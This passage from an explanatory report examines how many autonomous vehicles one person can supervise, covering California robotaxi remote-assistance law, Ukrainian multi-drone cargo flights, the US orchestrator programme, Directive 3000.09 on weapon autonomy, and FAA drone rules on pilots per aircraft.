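- The DMV can restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates.

Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can keep driverless cars out of an emergency area, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The 30-second rule addresses waits like the 53 minutes a city worker spent on hold in December, but it doesn't cover how quickly a company must respond when its own cars ask for help. Reports of immobilised vehicles would reveal another backlog after it happened, but not how close the agents are to being overloaded on a normal day.

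On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246, a state law that sets further requirements for emergencies (SFCTA, *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Companies will face penalties if their cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 and says companies must provide stronger operator support from 2028.

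An early version of the bill, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, would have required remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a California licence. That would have ended Waymo's use of Philippine agents for its California cars. The provisions had changed by the time the bill reached the governor. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, listed a US location and a US licence as requirements for remote drivers.

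GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, also mentions a minimum of one remote worker for every three cars. This ratio appears alongside the California licence rule for assistants, so it probably comes from an early version of the bill too. Under this ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 remote workers on duty instead of 70. If each car needed 30 seconds of help twice an hour, each worker would be busy for three minutes an hour.

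## One operator and several drones in service: Ukrainian cargo flights and the US orchestrator programme

Waymo's remote agents give a car a few seconds of advice and leave the driving to it. Ukrainian soldiers who send supplies to the front by drone divide the work differently. The drones fly themselves most of the way, and a person flies the last part. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes how one operator handles a group:

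1. The operator marks an area on a map.
2. Software plans a route for every drone and makes sure that the drones won't collide.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt.
4. The operator sees all the drones in one interface and can switch between them with a click.
5. In the final minutes, the operator takes manual control.

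The ministry doesn't explain why the operator takes over at the end, but it is probably because the delivery depends on things no map shows, such as whether the soldiers have moved since the morning or are standing where the load should land. On the way, each drone only has to follow a route, and a computer can do that for many drones at once. Handing control to the operator for the delivery is adaptable automation tied to a phase of the mission, much as the Defense Science Board recommended in 2012.

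Even a few minutes of manual flying limit the size of the group. Suppose a round trip takes 27 minutes of automatic flight and three minutes by hand. The fan-out formula gives 27/3 + 1 = 10 drones, but one operator can handle that many only if they arrive at least three minutes apart. If three arrive together, the last has to wait six minutes, possibly in a dangerous place. Launching the drones one after another helps space out their arrivals.

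The drones are still vulnerable to electronic warfare, although the ministry calls them "invulnerable" to it. Flying without satellite signals removes one weakness, but the operator still needs a working link to fly the last few minutes by hand, and jamming may well be worst near the front.

### Did the system double the deliveries?

The ministry reports that the "Da Vinci Wolves", an assault battalion that was among the first to use the system regularly, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. It credits the new technology, but doesn't say how many drones the battalion had before and after. With twice as many drones, the battalion might have doubled its deliveries using the old controls.

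The ministry also gives no figures for losses. If deliveries rose from 100 to 200 a month while lost drones rose from five to 40, the battalion would be losing four times as many drones per delivery. Without a similar battalion for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from better weather or a change in the fighting. The ministry also had a reason to publicise a success, because it is trying to expand the use of the technology.

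A regional recruitment office quoted in InternetUA's *Групове керування дронами* (2026) says the system reduces the load on operators, but gives no measurements. An operator who now makes twice as many manual deliveries in a shift could be busier than before.

Ukraine's main aim may be to need fewer operators rather than to lighten their workload. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the country is short of people and is building autonomy into its drones and ground robots so that one operator can run several at once. Measuring deliveries per operator-hour, alongside losses, would show whether the system helps with that shortage.

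### The US orchestrator programme

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, wants one person to be able to direct vehicles of different makes in the air, on land and at sea. Its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (AVO) programme concerns the software that would connect these vehicles. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports the department's announcement of 19 November that the programme had "advanced".

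So far, the programme has consisted of a competition, the AVO Challenge, which began on 13 January 2026 and asked companies to develop and demonstrate software that was close to ready for sale. The department evaluated how well the software would scale and whether it let operators give tasks to different vehicles and understand what those vehicles were doing. It will publish the results when the challenge ends.

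The rest is a stated intention. An official said the team was building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but the announcement gives no workload scores or number of vehicles per operator, and it doesn't specify which decisions the software would make alone. The CCAST team at Fort Campbell, by contrast, published its commanders' workload for each shift, including the bad shifts.

A mixed team is harder to supervise because vehicles of different makes may behave differently in the same situation. If the mountain rescue coordinator orders a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone and a boat to "hold", the first hovers, the second circles, and the third may drift. If they lose contact, one manufacturer's vehicle may come home while another's waits for contact to resume. A single button for all three makes the order easier to give, but the coordinator still has to remember how each vehicle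 will respond.

The programme has political support. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president had directed the military in June to adopt AI faster. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that the defence secretary had ordered a new office for uncrewed systems. The official quoted on AVO belongs to that office.

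### How the cost of a mistake changes the answer

Whether a vehicle should ask or act depends on how long an answer takes, as the Electric Elves calculations showed, and also on how much harm a wrong action would do. Suppose that asking the operator delays a cargo drone enough to cost the team 0.05 loads on average, and that the operator would prevent one mistake in every 100 deliveries. If a mistake costs *C* loads, asking is worthwhile when

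0.01 × *C* > 0.05,

which means when a mistake costs more than five loads. Dropping supplies in an empty field costs one load, so the drone should go ahead. Dropping them on a person is far worse than losing five loads, so if that is the likely mistake, the drone should ask. The software is equally reliable in both cases.

A person may also take over because they do the job better. If software failed to deliver 20 loads in 100 and an operator failed to deliver five, manual control would save 15 loads in every 100 flights, which is worth the delay even when nobody is at risk. That could be enough to explain why the Ukrainian flights end under manual control. When weapons are involved, the severity of a mistake matters more, and a person's judgement can be worth waiting for even if it is only slightly better than the software's.

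Legal duties also limit delegation. Saving enough time can make up for a lost load, but it can't cancel a duty to avoid attacking civilians.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive distinguishes weapons by what a person decides:

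- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.
- An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but an operator can override it, as in management by exception.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

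The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgement suits every situation. The directive also doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. Because it covers weapons, the military is much freer to automate a cargo flight. An orchestrator that commanded both armed and unarmed vehicles would therefore need different levels of automation for different orders, even when the orders came from the same screen.

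Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and considers the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon a serious gap. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

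### Jamming and approvals that mean little

Jamming gives armies a reason to delegate more. A vehicle that needs approval for each step is useless once its link fails, and an enemy can choose when to jam it. Supporters of delegation can also argue that people can exercise their judgement beforehand by deciding where a vehicle may operate, for how long and for what purpose. Directive 3000.09 partly allows for this. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended or, if they can't, to stop or get further input from the operator.

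But circumstances can change after a person has set those limits, and jamming makes it harder both to ask for approval and to correct a mistake. Jamming is a good reason to let a vehicle navigate, avoid collisions and return home on its own. It is a much weaker reason to let the vehicle decide to use force, since a vehicle that can't reach anyone can usually stop.

An army can also protect the link by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which have no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable solves the problem of jamming, but it doesn't give an operator any more attention to share among several drones, so the shortage of operators remains.

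Even over a good link, an approval may mean little if the supervisor has no time to check the decision. Suppose one person supervises 20 vehicles, and each needs a decision every five minutes. That makes four decisions a minute, or 15 seconds for each, about as long as the Patriot operators had. If a proper check takes a minute, the supervisor can check at most one decision in four. The other three have to wait or be approved at a glance. Under pressure the supervisor may well approve them at a glance, and the record would still include a human approval for every action.

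At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias support this warning. When plans were usually correct, operators came to accept them without examination.

Limiting decisions per person would address this better than limiting vehicles per person. Twenty cargo drones that each need one decision an hour leave a supervisor three minutes per decision, while two armed vehicles could overwhelm the same supervisor in a busy minute. Commanders could also record how long approvals take, and during training they could insert proposals known to be wrong to see whether supervisors catch them. Requests that a supervisor hasn't reached should stay in the queue, so that a lack of response never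 counts as approval to use force.

### Civil drones: one pilot, one aircraft, unless the regulator agrees

US civil rules are much stricter by default. Under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the federal regulations for small drones, nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, to know where it is and watch for other aircraft. The pilot is directly responsible for the drone and has the final say over its operation.

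A rescue coordinator flying five drones in five valleys under Part 107 would need waivers of both the one-drone rule and the line-of-sight rule. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly out of sight, and that this requirement has hampered flights over flooded roads and to isolated communities. Companies that deliver packages by drone beyond the operator's sight must also obtain an air carrier certificate, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

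The FAA has allowed much higher ratios in some cases. DroneDJ (2023) reported that the delivery company Matternet received a waiver to fly 20 drones per pilot, after first applying for three. DroneDJ also cited a McKinsey estimate that this ratio would cut the cost of a delivery to about $1.50 to $2.

Most of that saving comes from the first 20 drones. If a pilot costs $60 an hour and each drone makes two deliveries an hour, the pilot adds $30 to the cost of each delivery with one drone, $1.50 with 20 and 60 cents with 50. Going from 20 drones to 50 therefore saves only another 90 cents per delivery.

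FAA correspondence describes a plan by the delivery company UPS Flight Forward to move its pilots to a centre in Kentucky, where they would remotely fly drones in North Carolina, Florida and Ohio.

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, another delivery company, allowed one pilot to operate up to 50 drones between May and August 2025. The conditions show what the regulator wanted in return:

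- Only people taking part in the operation could enter the area.
- The drones followed routes that the company had planned in advance, although pilots could fly manually when necessary.
- An automatic boundary kept each drone inside the area, and a separate system could bring it down safely if its controls failed.
- The control station had to alert the pilot to a lost link, poor performance or a drone crossing the boundary.
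- A failure in one drone could not interfere with the others.

The last condition guards against the kind of problem that overloaded CCAST's commanders, when blocked drones delayed others nearby. The waiver kept the public out, so it doesn't show that one person can safely oversee 50 deliveries above a town.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a new set of rules that would make flights beyond line of sight routine. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, the final version was still under White House review, where it had been since July.

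| | Part 107 (in force) | Wing's waiver (expired) | Part 108 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the flight | A certified remote pilot | A certified remote pilot | A "flight coordinator", who needs no pilot's certificate |
| Drones per person | One | Up to 50 | The FAA would judge each proposal |
| Must someone see the drone? | Yes | Yes, unless another waiver applied | No |

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that flight coordinators would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary for safety. The proposal would also limit some companies' fleets, for example to 100 delivery drones under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. This limit applies to the company and doesn't determine how many drones one coordinator could oversee.

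DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups objected that the proposal would in effect rule out manual piloting, because coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems. A Ukrainian operator lands the cargo by hand, while an American coordinator might only be able to tell a drone to wait, land or go home. Such commands tolerate delay better than manual control and leave the coordinator more attention for the other drones. They are less useful when a drone is hovering over a garden and the safest way out isn't among the software's options.

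The drone company DroneUp opposes dropping the remote pilot altogether, arguing that the vague new title weakens accountability. It has a point about training, since someone who rarely intervenes still has to do it well. But keeping the title of pilot wouldn't ensure real control over 50 drones, because a pilot with the final say over every flight can still be too busy to exercise it.

Somebody or something also has to take over the pilot's job of watching for other aircraft. Under the proposal, drones would detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. Ryan reports that some aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, except in places such as around airports. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on these provisions, and a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision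 avoidance. If a low-flying aircraft without a transmitter crosses a delivery route, the coordinator may have no way of knowing it is there.
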